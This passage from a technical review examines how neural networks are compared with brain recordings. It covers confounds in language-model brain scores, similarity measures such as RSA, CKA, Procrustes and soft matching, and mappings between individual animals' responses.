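Even a high share Wᵢ along a strong pattern shows only that the pattern occurs in both the features and the recordings. The design of the experiment may have produced it in both. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models, and the best, GPT2-XL, reached the noise ceiling on one dataset. They suggested that the brain, like GPT2-XL, may be optimised to predict the next word. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) looked for patterns that the experimental design could have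 produced in three datasets behind this influential claim.

In that dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences in the scanner, with one scan per sentence. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so most test sentences had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. Scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading. To measure how much this similarity can raise scores, Feghhi and colleagues built features with no linguistic content, which encoded only which passage a scan belonged to and which scans were close in time. These features predicted the brain recordings better than GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for 82 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first of the dataset's two experiments and 63 per cent in the second.

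Keeping each passage entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set removes this advantage, and it also reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The middle layers predicted best when whole passages were held out but worst with random assignment, where the first and last layers predicted best. Across layers, the scores from the two ways of splitting the data had a correlation of −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second.

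Untrained language models also predict the brain above chance, which had led to speculation that the transformer architecture is itself brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues traced these predictions to sentence length and the position of the sentence in its passage, which accounted for 98 and 100 per cent of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained. An untrained network encodes both by accident. Its nonlinear function makes the average activation slightly positive, so summing activations over words gives a larger total for a longer sentence. GPT2 also adds a distinct vector to each word according to its position in the text, so sentences in the same position get similar activations.

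The trained model scored only slightly higher than the simple features. The table gives the R² on held-out passages, averaged over participants and without correction for noise. A static word embedding represents a word with the same list of numbers in every sentence.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 0.0315 | 0.0371 |
| Sentence length and position | 0.0134 | 0.0314 |
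| The same, plus static word embeddings | 0.0248 | 0.0395 |
| The same, plus word senses and syntax | 0.0268 | 0.0425 |
| All of these, plus GPT2-XL | 0.0319 | 0.0449 |

Adding GPT2-XL to all the simpler features improved R² by 19 per cent in the first experiment and 6 per cent in the second. Length, position and static word embeddings accounted for 81 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 90 per cent in the second, when the researchers chose the best combination of features for each voxel. An older set of embeddings that used no context gave similar figures.

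The other two datasets offered even less support for the original claim. One contained recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain while people read eight-word sentences, and a word's position in the sentence accounted for 82 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. In the other, people listened to stories in a scanner, and GPT2-XL predicted brain responses to held-out stories no better than a constant did.

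These percentages describe shared variance, which regression can't assign to either set of features. A model that represents language as the brain does would have to represent individual words, so its predictions should overlap with those of word embeddings. Word position may also be more than an artefact, because the original study of the electrode data linked the steady rise in activity across a sentence to the construction of its meaning. The results still undermine the inference that the brain predicts the next word, since features that don't predict words explain most of the same variance. Feghhi and colleagues caution that the gap between simple and complex features may be larger in datasets with many hours of recordings per person.

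Their method is a useful template for controls. They hold out whole passages or stories, fit the simple features together with the network's, and report what the network adds beyond them. The simple features need their own ridge penalty, because a single shared penalty puts a one-column feature like sentence length at a disadvantage against a network layer with 1,600 columns.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied stricter controls to three other language datasets. The controls included random features with as many dimensions as the model's, random features that varied as smoothly over time as the model's, and the model's own features shifted in time or computed from shuffled words. In 414 comparisons, the model's real features never beat both a baseline of simple features and the best of these controls. The analysis could detect known signals, such as word onsets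 and an artificial signal that Jia planted.

This is weaker evidence against language models than it first appears. The real features had a positive correlation with held-out responses in only 35 of the 414 comparisons, so in most cases there was no successful prediction for the controls to explain. One dataset supplied 378 of the comparisons. Some of the controls came from the language model, with the layers relabelled or the context changed. If the real features predict no better than such a control, the exact layer or context made no difference, but other information from the model could still be useful.

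### Backgrounds in object pictures

Image datasets have similar problems, including the one that Brain-Score uses for IT. Its objects appear on random backgrounds, which were meant to ensure that a good prediction reflects object recognition. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) tested whether the backgrounds achieve this.

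The dataset includes pictures of the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds. Malhotra and Bowers fitted the usual regression and then tested it on 168 pairs of these pictures. The network received either the picture that the macaque had seen, as a control, or the matching picture with a different background. The variance explained fell by more than half in all four networks when the background differed, so the score depended partly on the background.

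The score can fall by more than half even if backgrounds supply less than half of it. Suppose the responses and the predictions each have an object part and an independent background part, and the background supplies 30 per cent of the variance in each. With the wrong background, only the object parts still match, so the correlation falls to 70 per cent of its former value and the squared correlation to 49 per cent. The wrong background adds misleading information to the regression's input as well as removing useful information. A baseline that gives the network the background without the object would provide a fairer estimate of the background's contribution.

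If IT neurons respond to the scene behind an object, a complete model of IT should predict those responses too, so predicting them isn't necessarily a fault. But the score then measures how well a network predicts IT activity in general, and researchers can't cite it as evidence that the network recognises objects as macaques do.

Malhotra and Bowers add that the score with the wrong background doesn't isolate object recognition either. The object's texture was the same in both conditions, and image networks rely heavily on texture, whereas people identify objects mainly by shape. Since texture and shape are correlated in ordinary photographs, a network could predict a shape-selective neuron from texture alone. To separate the two, researchers would need pictures in which shape, texture and background vary independently, and would have to test the regression on combinations it wasn't fitted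 on.

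## What changes under stricter comparisons?

Linear regression can undo any rotation, stretching or mixing of a network's features, so a linear score can't show whether a network and a brain area differ in those ways. Researchers who care about these differences use stricter measures that allow fewer of these transformations.

### Six measures and the changes they ignore

The table starts with the most permissive measure. X holds the network's features and Y the neural responses, with one row per stimulus, and every column has a mean of zero. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries, and ⟨X, Y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

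| Measure | How to calculate it | Fits a mapping? | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Predict Y as XB, where B can be any matrix, and score the predictions | Yes | Any invertible linear change to X |
| RSA | Correlate the distances between stimuli in X with those in Y | No | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
| CKA | ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖) | No | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
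| Procrustes | Largest ⟨XQ, Y⟩ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖), where Q can only rotate or reflect | Yes | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
| Soft matching | Largest Σ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit *i* and neuron *j*, and P is a table of fractional pairings | Yes | The order of the units |
| One-to-one matching | Average correlation after the best pairing, using every unit once | Yes | The order of the units |

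RSA, CKA and Procrustes all give a perfect score if the network's features are a rotated copy of the responses, but they penalise other differences to different degrees. Many studies, though, use a version of RSA that ignores rotation only approximately. It defines the distance between two stimuli as 1 minus the correlation between their response patterns, and the correlation subtracts each pattern's mean over units, which a rotation can change. If researchers compare the ranks of the distances, as Gokce and colleagues do, RSA also ignores any change that keeps the distances in the same order.

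One-to-one matching requires equal numbers of units, which a network and a recording almost never have. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) removes this requirement by splitting units into fractions. With N units and M neurons, each row of the matching matrix P sums to 1/N and each column to 1/M, so all units count equally, as do all neurons. Pairing each neuron with its most similar unit also allows unequal numbers, but it lets a large network match smaller networks that are unlike each other. Suppose two networks of three units have nothing in common, and a network of six units contains copies of both. Pairing each small network's units with the most similar units in the large network gives a perfect score, as linear regression would. Soft matching gives 0.5, because half of the large network has no counterpart in the small one.

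The next table compares a network with two uncorrelated features of equal variance, a and b, to three other networks. In each comparison, the regression predicts a and b from the other network's features.

| Features of the other network | Linear regression | CKA | Procrustes | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b and a (reordered) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2 (rotated) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
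| 10a and b (stretched) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1 |

The last row shows that the measures can't simply be ranked from least to most strict. The stretching doesn't change the soft-matching score because correlations don't depend on the scale of each unit. Khosla and Williams also define a distance-based version, whose score would change.

### How RSA relates to encoding models

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) show that RSA and encoding models both test hypotheses about the same matrix, G = YYᵀ/M, where M is the number of neurons. Each entry Gᵢⱼ measures how similarly the population responds to stimuli *i* and *j*. The squared distance between the two stimuli, averaged over neurons, is Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ, so G determines all the distances that RSA uses.

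Ridge regression implies a prediction about G before any fitting, because its penalty treats each neuron's weights as independent random draws with mean zero and equal variance. Suppose pictures A, B and C have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ responds to them with w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. Across many such neurons, the product of the responses to A and B averages zero, while the product for A and C averages the variance of the weights. The corresponding entries of XXᵀ are 0 and 1. The expected G is therefore proportional to XXᵀ, which also represents the network in CKA and in RSA with Euclidean distances.

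If all the neurons respond only to the first feature, their geometry doesn't match XXᵀ, which lowers the network's RSA score. Ridge regression can still learn the correct weights from the training stimuli and predict new responses well. RSA thus tests whether the network already weights its features as the brain area does, while an encoding model tests whether some weighting of those features can predict the responses. Researchers can also combine the two by fitting an encoding model and then applying RSA to its predictions.

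### Rotation against ridge regression in human fMRI

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, measured how flexible a mapping networks need to match the brain, using fMRI data from eight people looking at photographs. From each person's data alone, they learned an embedding, a compact description of the responses that stays stable when the person sees the same picture again. They then mapped the final layers of four networks to these embeddings, using either ridge regression or a mapping that can only rotate, apart from adjusting for different numbers of dimensions.

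Each mapping was tested on 515 held-out pictures by counting how often the embedding predicted for a picture was closer to that picture's measured embedding than to any other picture's. Random guessing would succeed 0.2 per cent of the time. The language model received text instead of the pictures.

| Network | Correct with rotation | Correct with ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| ViT AugReg (image classifier) | 0.29 | 0.41 |
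| DINOv2 (trained on images without labels) | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (trained on images and captions) | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| MiniLM (language model) | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The best score under rotation was 0.29, from the image classifier. Under ridge regression the best score was 0.51, from a different network, and the image classifier came third. DINOv2's score more than doubled from rotation to ridge regression, so it seems to contain much of the relevant information, but with the wrong weights or in the wrong combinations.

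Marcos-Manchón and colleagues fitted rotations between two people's brains without using any pictures that both people had seen, and rotation alone still scored 0.82. When they trained on shared pictures, rotation scored 0.882 and ridge regression 0.886. Brains therefore seem to differ from each other by little more than a rotation, while networks also differ from brains in other ways.

Some of this contrast may come from the method. The same kind of encoder produced all the brain embeddings and may have given them a similar spread of variance across dimensions. The networks' features didn't go through this encoder, so their spread may differ, and a rotation can't correct that. Equalising the variances of the networks' principal components before the rotation would show how much this matters. The near tie between rotation and ridge regression is also weaker evidence than it looks, because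 each pair of people shared at most 485 training pictures, which gave ridge regression little data for improving on a rotation.

The results depend on the score as well as the mapping. After ridge regression, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also compared the distances between pictures. For all three image networks, the predicted distances correlated with the measured ones at 0.57 or 0.58, compared with 0.63 between brains. On this score, the networks perform about equally and nearly as well as another brain, although they identify far fewer pictures.

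### High scores with task information missing

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested whether a high enough score on any of these measures guarantees that a model contains the information that matters for the task. They used recordings from five experiments on monkeys. In place of a model, they filled a table of the same shape as a neural recording with random numbers, then adjusted the numbers step by step to raise the similarity score. During the optimization, they trained linear classifiers to decode task variables from the table.

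In one experiment, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and reported either the colour or the direction of motion, depending on a cue. Cloos and colleagues compared synthetic data with recordings from the frontal eye field, an area that helps direct gaze. The CKA and unpenalised regression scores both approached 1 while the synthetic data still contained less information about the cue than the recordings did. A high score is easy to reach with unpenalised regression here because they scored it on the same data used for the fit. But ridge regression had the same problem at some penalties, even though they scored it on held-out experimental conditions.

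The cause is that these scores mostly reflect the patterns with the largest variance. If the cue accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in a recording, a model can reach an R² of 0.99 without representing it. CKA favours large patterns even more strongly. Cloos and colleagues derive what happens when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component of a dataset and the result is compared with the original. If λₖ is the variance of that component, then approximately

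CKA = 1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Procrustes = 1 − λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ

If four components have variances of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, the second accounts for 9 per cent of the total variance. Replacing it lowers the Procrustes score to 0.91, but CKA only to 0.99. Many researchers also convert the Procrustes score into an angle and rescale it so that 1 still means a perfect match. The angular score falls to 0.73, because small departures from a perfect correlation correspond to fairly large angles.

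In the optimised data, angular Procrustes captured the smaller components at much lower scores than CKA did. The order in which components appeared depended on their variances and hardly at all on anything specific to neurons, since random data with the same variances gave nearly the same curves.

The same score can be good on one measure and poor on another. Cloos and colleagues measured the score at which the synthetic data contained about 90 per cent of the decodable task information. For recordings from prefrontal cortex, this score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. It also varied between datasets on the same measure. The angular Procrustes score had to exceed about 0.5 for the prefrontal recordings but about 0.8 for those from the frontal eye field.

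Optimising pairs of measures together shows which combinations of scores are possible. On the frontal eye field data, an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 guaranteed high scores on CKA and unpenalised regression, but the reverse didn't hold. This is expected for regression, since a rotation is one of the linear mappings it can fit. The cross-validated ridge regression score could vary independently of the Procrustes score, presumably because a good match on all the conditions together doesn't ensure good predictions for conditions left out of the fit.

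No network computed these synthetic tables from a stimulus, and the optimiser was free to exploit any weakness in the score. A network trained on the task would probably represent the cue, because it needs the cue to choose the right answer. The experiment shows that the score alone can't establish whether a network represents the cue, but decoding the task variables directly is an easy way to check.

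### Do individual units matter?

Soft matching is only useful if the tuning of individual units is more than an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Khosla and Williams argue that it is. In their view, the common argument that the next layer's weights can compensate for any invertible change to the current layer leaves out the nonlinear function, which acts on each unit separately. A rectified linear unit, for example, sets negative values to zero, so rotating the activations before this step changes which values the network discards.

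They tested whether separately trained networks arrive at the same axes. They took two image classifiers, gradually rotated the activations of one towards a random set of axes, and measured soft matching at each stage. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference on average. Instead, the similarity fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened in both early and late layers, and for networks with different starting weights, different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) or different training images. The networks thus have privileged axes, although the match between units was well short of perfect. RSA, CKA and Procrustes can't detect this because they ignore rotation. (Whether networks must share axes in theory is a separate question.)

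Khosla and Williams then compared four image classifiers with fMRI responses in three pathways of human visual cortex: the ventral, dorsal and lateral streams. Researchers associate the dorsal and lateral streams more with action, movement and social perception. Linear regression ranked the networks similarly in all three streams and didn't distinguish convolutional networks from transformers. With soft matching, the convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than the transformers did, and all four networks matched the ventral stream better than they matched the other two streams.

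Khosla and Williams consider these results more plausible because the networks had learned to categorise objects and the ventral stream supports object recognition. But agreement with expectations is weak support for a measure meant to test those expectations. The comparison included only four networks. Each voxel averages many neurons, so there is no obvious reason a single network unit should match it. The final layers also differ in ways unrelated to vision, since the features from AlexNet and ResNet50 come after a rectifying step and can't be negative, while the transformer's can. That alone might affect how well single units match voxels. A model recovery test with soft matching would be a better check.

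### Reorganising the units of a digit classifier

Measures without a fitted mapping avoid the risk that a score reflects the mapping rather than the network, but they have their own limitations. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) demonstrated one in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* by changing how a network organises its units. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with a second objective that pushed units preferring the same digit to respond alike. In ordinary networks, many units responded to several digits to varying degrees. With the extra objective, units formed distinct groups that each specialised in one digit. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5 per cent of digits correctly.

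To describe this organisation, Bertram and colleagues treat each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses to all the stimuli, and call the cloud of points the encoding manifold. They compare two clouds with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is based on the matching of points that best preserves the distances within each cloud. The table gives the average similarity to ordinary networks over 20 training runs of each kind.

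| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (R²) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. The specialised networks also processed digits through more separate groups of connections and were slightly worse at recognising heavily blurred digits (28 per cent correct against 32). RSA, CKA and Procrustes were still somewhat sensitive to the extra objective. When the researchers made it five times as strong, RSA fell to 0.90 and CKA to 0.94.

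The extra objective directly changes the property that Gromov–Wasserstein similarity measures, which makes the large fall in similarity less surprising. The measure also compares only distances within each cloud, so it could give a high score to two networks whose units form similar clusters but respond to entirely different things. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that the extra objective sharpened the units' tuning and altered their connections at the same time, and that nobody has yet validated the measure for comparing models with brains.

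The experiment didn't include linear regression, but regression would probably have missed the change too. If a rotation accounts for 94 per cent of the variance, the best linear mapping accounts for at least as much on the same data. Adding soft matching would be more informative, since it is sensitive to the tuning of single units.

In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues also compared subsets of about 100 neurons with the full population. RSA and CKA stayed near their maximum whether the subset covered the whole encoding manifold or came from a few small neighbourhoods. This insensitivity is a weakness for studying how functions are divided among neurons. It can be an advantage for comparing a network with a brain, because electrodes reach only a small sample of neurons and a useful score shouldn't depend heavily on which ones.

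### Do the measures rank models alike?

The choice of similarity measure matters because different measures can rank the same models differently. Cloos and colleagues compared the monkey recordings with recurrent networks trained on the coloured-dots task, which varied across three architectures and three nonlinear functions. Angular Procrustes, CKA and ridge regression ranked different networks as most similar to the brain. They also gave different results on whether the networks beat a simple baseline, the recording averaged over all conditions, which keeps the changes over time but removes everything that depends on the stimulus or the monkey's choice.

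*How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared how 69 Brain-Score tests ranked 80 networks and found an average correlation between the rankings of only 0.198. The tests also cover different brain areas, different images, and behaviour as well as neural activity, so the low correlation doesn't show that similarity measures themselves disagree that much. A network could predict V1 well and people's errors badly without any fault in either test. Tests of the same area, such as V4 or IT, agreed with each other more than with the rest.

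When tests agree little with each other, any overall ranking depends on how researchers combine them. The top two networks on Brain-Score ranked 71st and 75th on neural scores, and led overall because of their behavioural scores. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged the networks' ranks instead of their scores, the new ranking correlated at just 0.47 with the official one.

Gokce and colleagues compared the measures more directly by applying them to the same networks, layers and recordings. Plain RSA and CKA showed the same main trend as ridge regression, with similarity to the brain rising with the amount of pretraining and then levelling off, but the differences between networks were less pronounced. When the researchers fitted a linear mapping first and applied RSA or CKA to its predictions, the results followed ridge regression closely, as expected of measures that share a fitted mapping.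 They also used ridge regression to choose the layers for every measure, which may have increased the agreement, and they don't report how strongly the measures' rankings of the networks correlate. Their check supports the broad trend but doesn't show whether the measures would rank the same network highest in a group with similar scores.

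## Can comparisons between brains settle which mapping to use?

No two macaques have identical neurons, yet neuroscientists assume that healthy macaques recognise objects in the same way. A model of macaque vision therefore needs to resemble a macaque's brain only as closely as another macaque's brain does. Thobani and colleagues use this idea to choose the mapping. They look for the mappings that align one animal's responses with another's, then allow only those between a network and a brain.

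Human brains differ enough from one another to rule out the strictest mappings. The number of neurons in the neocortex varies by up to a factor of two, and the number of identifiable brain areas can also vary. If a mapping had to pair every neuron with exactly one counterpart, one person's brain would fail as a model of another's.

### The inter-animal transform class

Thobani and colleagues define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between individuals of a population as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if the second contains all of the first and more. For example, permutations are stricter than linear mappings because permutations are only one kind of linear mapping. A stricter set qualifies only if it predicts as well as a looser one.

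Even the best possible mapping from one animal's responses to another's may predict imperfectly. If two pictures produce the same response in one animal's V4 but different responses in another's, no function of the first animal's responses can predict both of the second animal's responses.

The definition is too narrow to use if taken literally. For any finite group of animals, the smallest set would contain just the best mapping for each pair, and those mappings couldn't be applied to a new animal or a network. Researchers need families of functions that they can fit to new cases, and they can only find the best family among those they try.

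Thobani and colleagues judge each family by its accuracy within an area and by its specificity, which is its ability to match responses of the same kind while separating responses of different kinds. They measure specificity with a silhouette score. For the responses *i* of one area in one individual,

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

where a(i) is the average dissimilarity between these responses and those of the same area in other individuals, and b(i) is the average dissimilarity to responses from all other areas. A score near 1 means that the mapping separates the areas well. The table shows the calculation for three invented mappings, with dissimilarity defined as 1 minus similarity.

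| Mapping | Similarity, same area | Similarity, different areas | a | b | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Intermediate | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Very flexible | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Both the very strict mapping and the very flexible one score badly, the first because it barely matches the same area across two individuals and the second because it makes different areas look alike.

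The formula also gives more accurate mappings a higher silhouette for the same gap between same-area and different-area similarity. A mapping with similarities of 0.40 for the same area and 0.10 for different areas has the same gap as the intermediate mapping, but its silhouette is only 0.33. So when accurate mappings turn out to be specific, this is partly because of how the silhouette is defined.

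### Copies of one network

The first test used networks in place of animals, because researchers can record every unit of a network for as many images as they like. Thobani and colleagues took a version of AlexNet that predicts mouse visual cortex well and trained copies from different random starting weights, with the training images in different orders. They made the units more like neurons by adding noise resembling the variability of spike counts and by using a smooth activation function called softplus:

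softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ)

Here x is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs. The output is close to zero when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. They then predicted each copy's responses to 10,000 photographs from another copy's, fitting on four fifths of the photographs.

Ridge regression predicted the outputs of the middle layers only moderately well. The copies turned out to be much more alike than this suggests. Before the activation function, the summed inputs of a layer in one copy were close to a linear function of those in another. The activation function disturbed this relation, and at the summed inputs of the next layer it was nearly linear again. Thobani and colleagues call this alternation the zippering effect, and they designed a mapping to allow for it:

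1. Invert the activation function to recover the summed inputs of the first copy's units, using x = ln(eʸ − 1), where y is a unit's output.
2. Apply a fitted linear mapping to predict the summed inputs of the second copy's units.
3. Apply softplus to turn these into predicted outputs.

Suppose a unit in the first copy has the summed input x and a unit in the second copy has −x. The table shows each step for three stimuli.

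| Output in first copy | After step 1 | After step 2 (multiply by −1) | Predicted output in second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.13 | 2 | −2 | 0.13 |
| 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.13 | −2 | 2 | 2.13 |

The predictions are exact. No straight line from the first column to the last fits all three stimuli, because a line through the top and bottom rows would predict 1.56 for the middle row.

The activation-function mapping predicted the same layer in another copy substantially better than ridge regression, and with higher specificity. The seven-layer network that Thobani and colleagues trained on a million response patterns was not substantially more accurate, which suggests that the activation-function mapping was already close to the best possible. The seven-layer network had lower specificity because its extra flexibility helped it predict one layer from a different one.

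Soft matching, which pairs individual units, had the opposite problem. It predicted the same layer in another copy too poorly to clearly identify it as the same layer. It also got the order of the layers wrong, scoring layers 2 and 3 as less alike than layers 2 and 4. RSA also had lower specificity than the activation-function mapping, especially after the researchers squared its correlations to make them comparable with R². Squaring made a difference because silhouettes depend on the scale of the similarity score.

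Step 1 works only because softplus gives a different output for every input. Many networks instead use rectified linear units, which turn all negative inputs into zero, so those inputs can't be recovered. Even with softplus, inversion magnifies small errors in outputs near zero. For example, outputs of 0.01 and 0.02 correspond to summed inputs of −4.6 and −3.9.

### Thirty-one mice

Nobody knows the exact activation function of a mouse neuron, so Thobani and colleagues use an approximation for real recordings. They replace step 1 with a power transformation that makes each neuron's responses closer to normally distributed, as the summed inputs in their networks were, and they replace the softplus in step 3 with an exponential function. Among the simulated copies, this approximation still predicted better than ridge regression, but by a smaller margin than the exact version.

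The mouse data came from electrodes in six brain areas of 31 mice, which saw each of 118 stimuli 50 times. The researchers predicted each mouse's neurons from the pooled neurons of the other mice. The approximate activation-function mapping was the most accurate, followed by ridge regression, which was substantially more accurate than soft matching. Soft matching also had the lowest specificity.

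The improvement over ridge regression may not come entirely from the activation function. An earlier version of this work, *Inter-animal transforms as a guide to model-brain comparison* (Sagastuy Brena, Nayebi and colleagues, 2023), attributed it to the combination of a nonlinear output and an assumption of Poisson noise, in which the variance of a spike count equals its mean. Ridge regression assumes the same noise at every firing rate, so a few highly active responses can dominate the fit. Fitting a linear output with Poisson noise, or the nonlinear output with squared error, would separate the two effects.

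### Where ridge regression did best

For the human test, Thobani and colleagues used fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They mapped each person's responses to every other person's in V1, V2, V3, V4 and one higher area in each of the lateral, ventral and parietal streams. Ridge regression had the highest accuracy and specificity in this test. Its scores also matched the order of the areas in the visual hierarchy most closely.

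The activation-function mapping was almost as accurate as ridge regression. Thobani and colleagues suggest that fMRI is too coarse to show the effect of the activation function. This is plausible because averaging over a voxel's neurons can make their responses look linear. Lasso regressions, which keep fewer non-zero weights than ridge, were less accurate and less specific, whether or not the weights had to be positive.

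By that definition, ridge regression is the best candidate for human fMRI among the mappings they tried. But they didn't try rotations, which are stricter than general linear mappings. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues found that a rotation aligned two people's fMRI embeddings almost as well as ridge regression. If that result extends to ordinary voxel responses, rotations would be the better candidate. The choice would matter a great deal, because networks matched those embeddings much worse under rotation than under ridge regression.

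### Accuracy without a trade-off?

Thobani and colleagues conclude that predicting the brain and identifying its mechanisms do not inherently conflict, since in each population the most accurate practical mapping was also highly specific. But Avitan and Golan found a conflict when they simulated human choices. More flexible mappings predicted people's choices better but recovered the true model less often.

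The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A silhouette score measures how well a mapping separates areas of a brain or layers of a network, and V1 differs from a face-selective area far more than two good models of V1 differ from each other. A mapping could therefore separate all the areas and still make the models look alike. A model recovery test, in which one network stands in for the brain and several others are the candidate models, would show whether a mapping that separates areas also separates models.

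The mouse data provide a partial check. Thobani and colleagues compared five layers from each of four networks with the mouse recordings and measured how far apart the networks' scores were. Stricter mappings separated the networks more when the networks were used to predict neurons, but less when neurons were used to predict the networks. Averaged over both directions, the mappings separated the networks by roughly similar amounts. In an intermediate version of the work, also called *Inter-animal transforms as a guide to model-brain comparison*, they acknowledge that soft matching separated some pairs of models better. A wide separation is also no use if the wrong model scores highest, which nobody can check when the true model is unknown.

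### How much do the recordings reveal about individual differences?

Electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of an area's neurons, so two animals can look different because researchers sampled different neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, calculate the size of this effect for CKA. With Q neurons recorded from each of two populations whose effective dimensionality is γ, the usual estimate is too low by a factor of about

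1 / (1 + (γ − 1)/Q)

Two samples of 100 neurons from a single population with 100 effective dimensions would therefore score about 0.50, although the true value is 1. Chun and colleagues derived a correction and tested it by comparing separate groups of electrodes in the same area of the same macaque, which should score 1. The corrected scores were close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between two macaques, they were about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT.

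These values suggest that a rotation is not enough to align two macaques' IT, because CKA would be 1 if it were. However, the correction assumes that the electrodes are a representative sample, and an array covers only a small patch of cortex. Two arrays in different parts of IT could give a low CKA even if the two animals' IT were very similar overall.

General linear mappings also leave variance unexplained. *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (Kar and DiCarlo, 2025) reports responses to 640 images in eight macaques. Some neurons had a near match in another animal, but most did not. Linear regression from one animal's IT to another's explained about 60 per cent of the variance, even after extrapolating to larger samples of neurons. Kar and DiCarlo infer that individuals also differ nonlinearly. The activation function could account for some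 of the remaining 40 per cent, and some may be information present in only one animal's IT, which no mapping could recover.

The number of stimuli also affects which mapping predicts best. With 118 stimuli, or even 1,000, there is too little data to fit a flexible mapping well, so a stricter mapping may predict better now but worse in a larger experiment. Thobani and colleagues could compare ridge regression with a very flexible mapping only in the simulated population, where data were unlimited. That population consisted of differently seeded copies of AlexNet, which have the same architecture, number of units and training images, whereas animals differ in their genes, their anatomy and what they have seen. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that random seeds may not produce the kind of variation found between brains.

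Measuring specificity also assumes that the accepted borders of brain areas are correct. If an accepted area actually contained two functionally different parts, a mapping that kept them apart would score lower for failing to match the area with itself. Thobani and colleagues reply that the transform class doesn't depend on known borders. With enough data, they hope to learn it directly by searching for small groups of neurons that correspond across individuals. Nobody has done this yet, but it could reveal finer divisions than current maps of the brain show.

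### Predicting the network from the brain

Two brains of the same species should each predict the other, so Thobani and colleagues want researchers to map in both directions between a network and a brain. Most brain scores measure only how well the network predicts the brain, and the regression can give little or no weight to network features that have no counterpart in the brain. When the recordings also have to predict every unit of the network, those features lower the score.

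The clearest example comes from topographic networks, whose units lie on a simulated sheet. Their training includes an additional objective that favors similar responses in nearby units, as is often seen in nearby neurons in visual cortex. Earlier work had found that networks with a moderate weight on this objective best reproduced the layout of visual cortex, but linear regression from the networks to the brain did not distinguish these networks from ones trained without the objective. One-to-one matching did, but its accuracy was so low that the evidence was hard to judge.

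Thobani and colleagues repeated the comparison with ridge regression in both directions, using fMRI responses from higher ventral cortex. Predicting the brain from the networks again hardly separated the networks. Predicting the networks from the brain separated them strongly, much more than soft matching did, and ranked those with a weight of 0.25 or 0.5 on the spatial objective highest. Khosla and Williams had used a comparison of two convolutional networks with two networks that have transformer components to argue for soft matching. Mapping in both directions also separated these two groups more than soft matching did.

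In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) found the same asymmetry in recordings from macaque IT. The stimuli were 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, plus 300 outlines, drawings and other stylised versions, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Networks that explained about half the variance of the neurons often had many units that couldn't be predicted from the neurons. The parts of the networks that matched the neurons were better at predicting human behaviour. This is some evidence that the unmatched parts aren't just features of IT that the electrodes missed.

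Muzellec and Kar add that mappings between monkeys are symmetric, but this is a weak control on its own, because two similar samples of neurons should predict each other equally well even if they do so badly. It is more useful to test whether IT neurons predict another monkey's neurons better than they predict network units. The 60 per cent figure between monkeys suggests that they do, because IT recordings in another study explained only 12 per cent of the variance in a standard network's units. The true gap is probably smaller, since the 60 per cent figure includes an extrapolation to more neurons and the 12 per cent figure doesn't.

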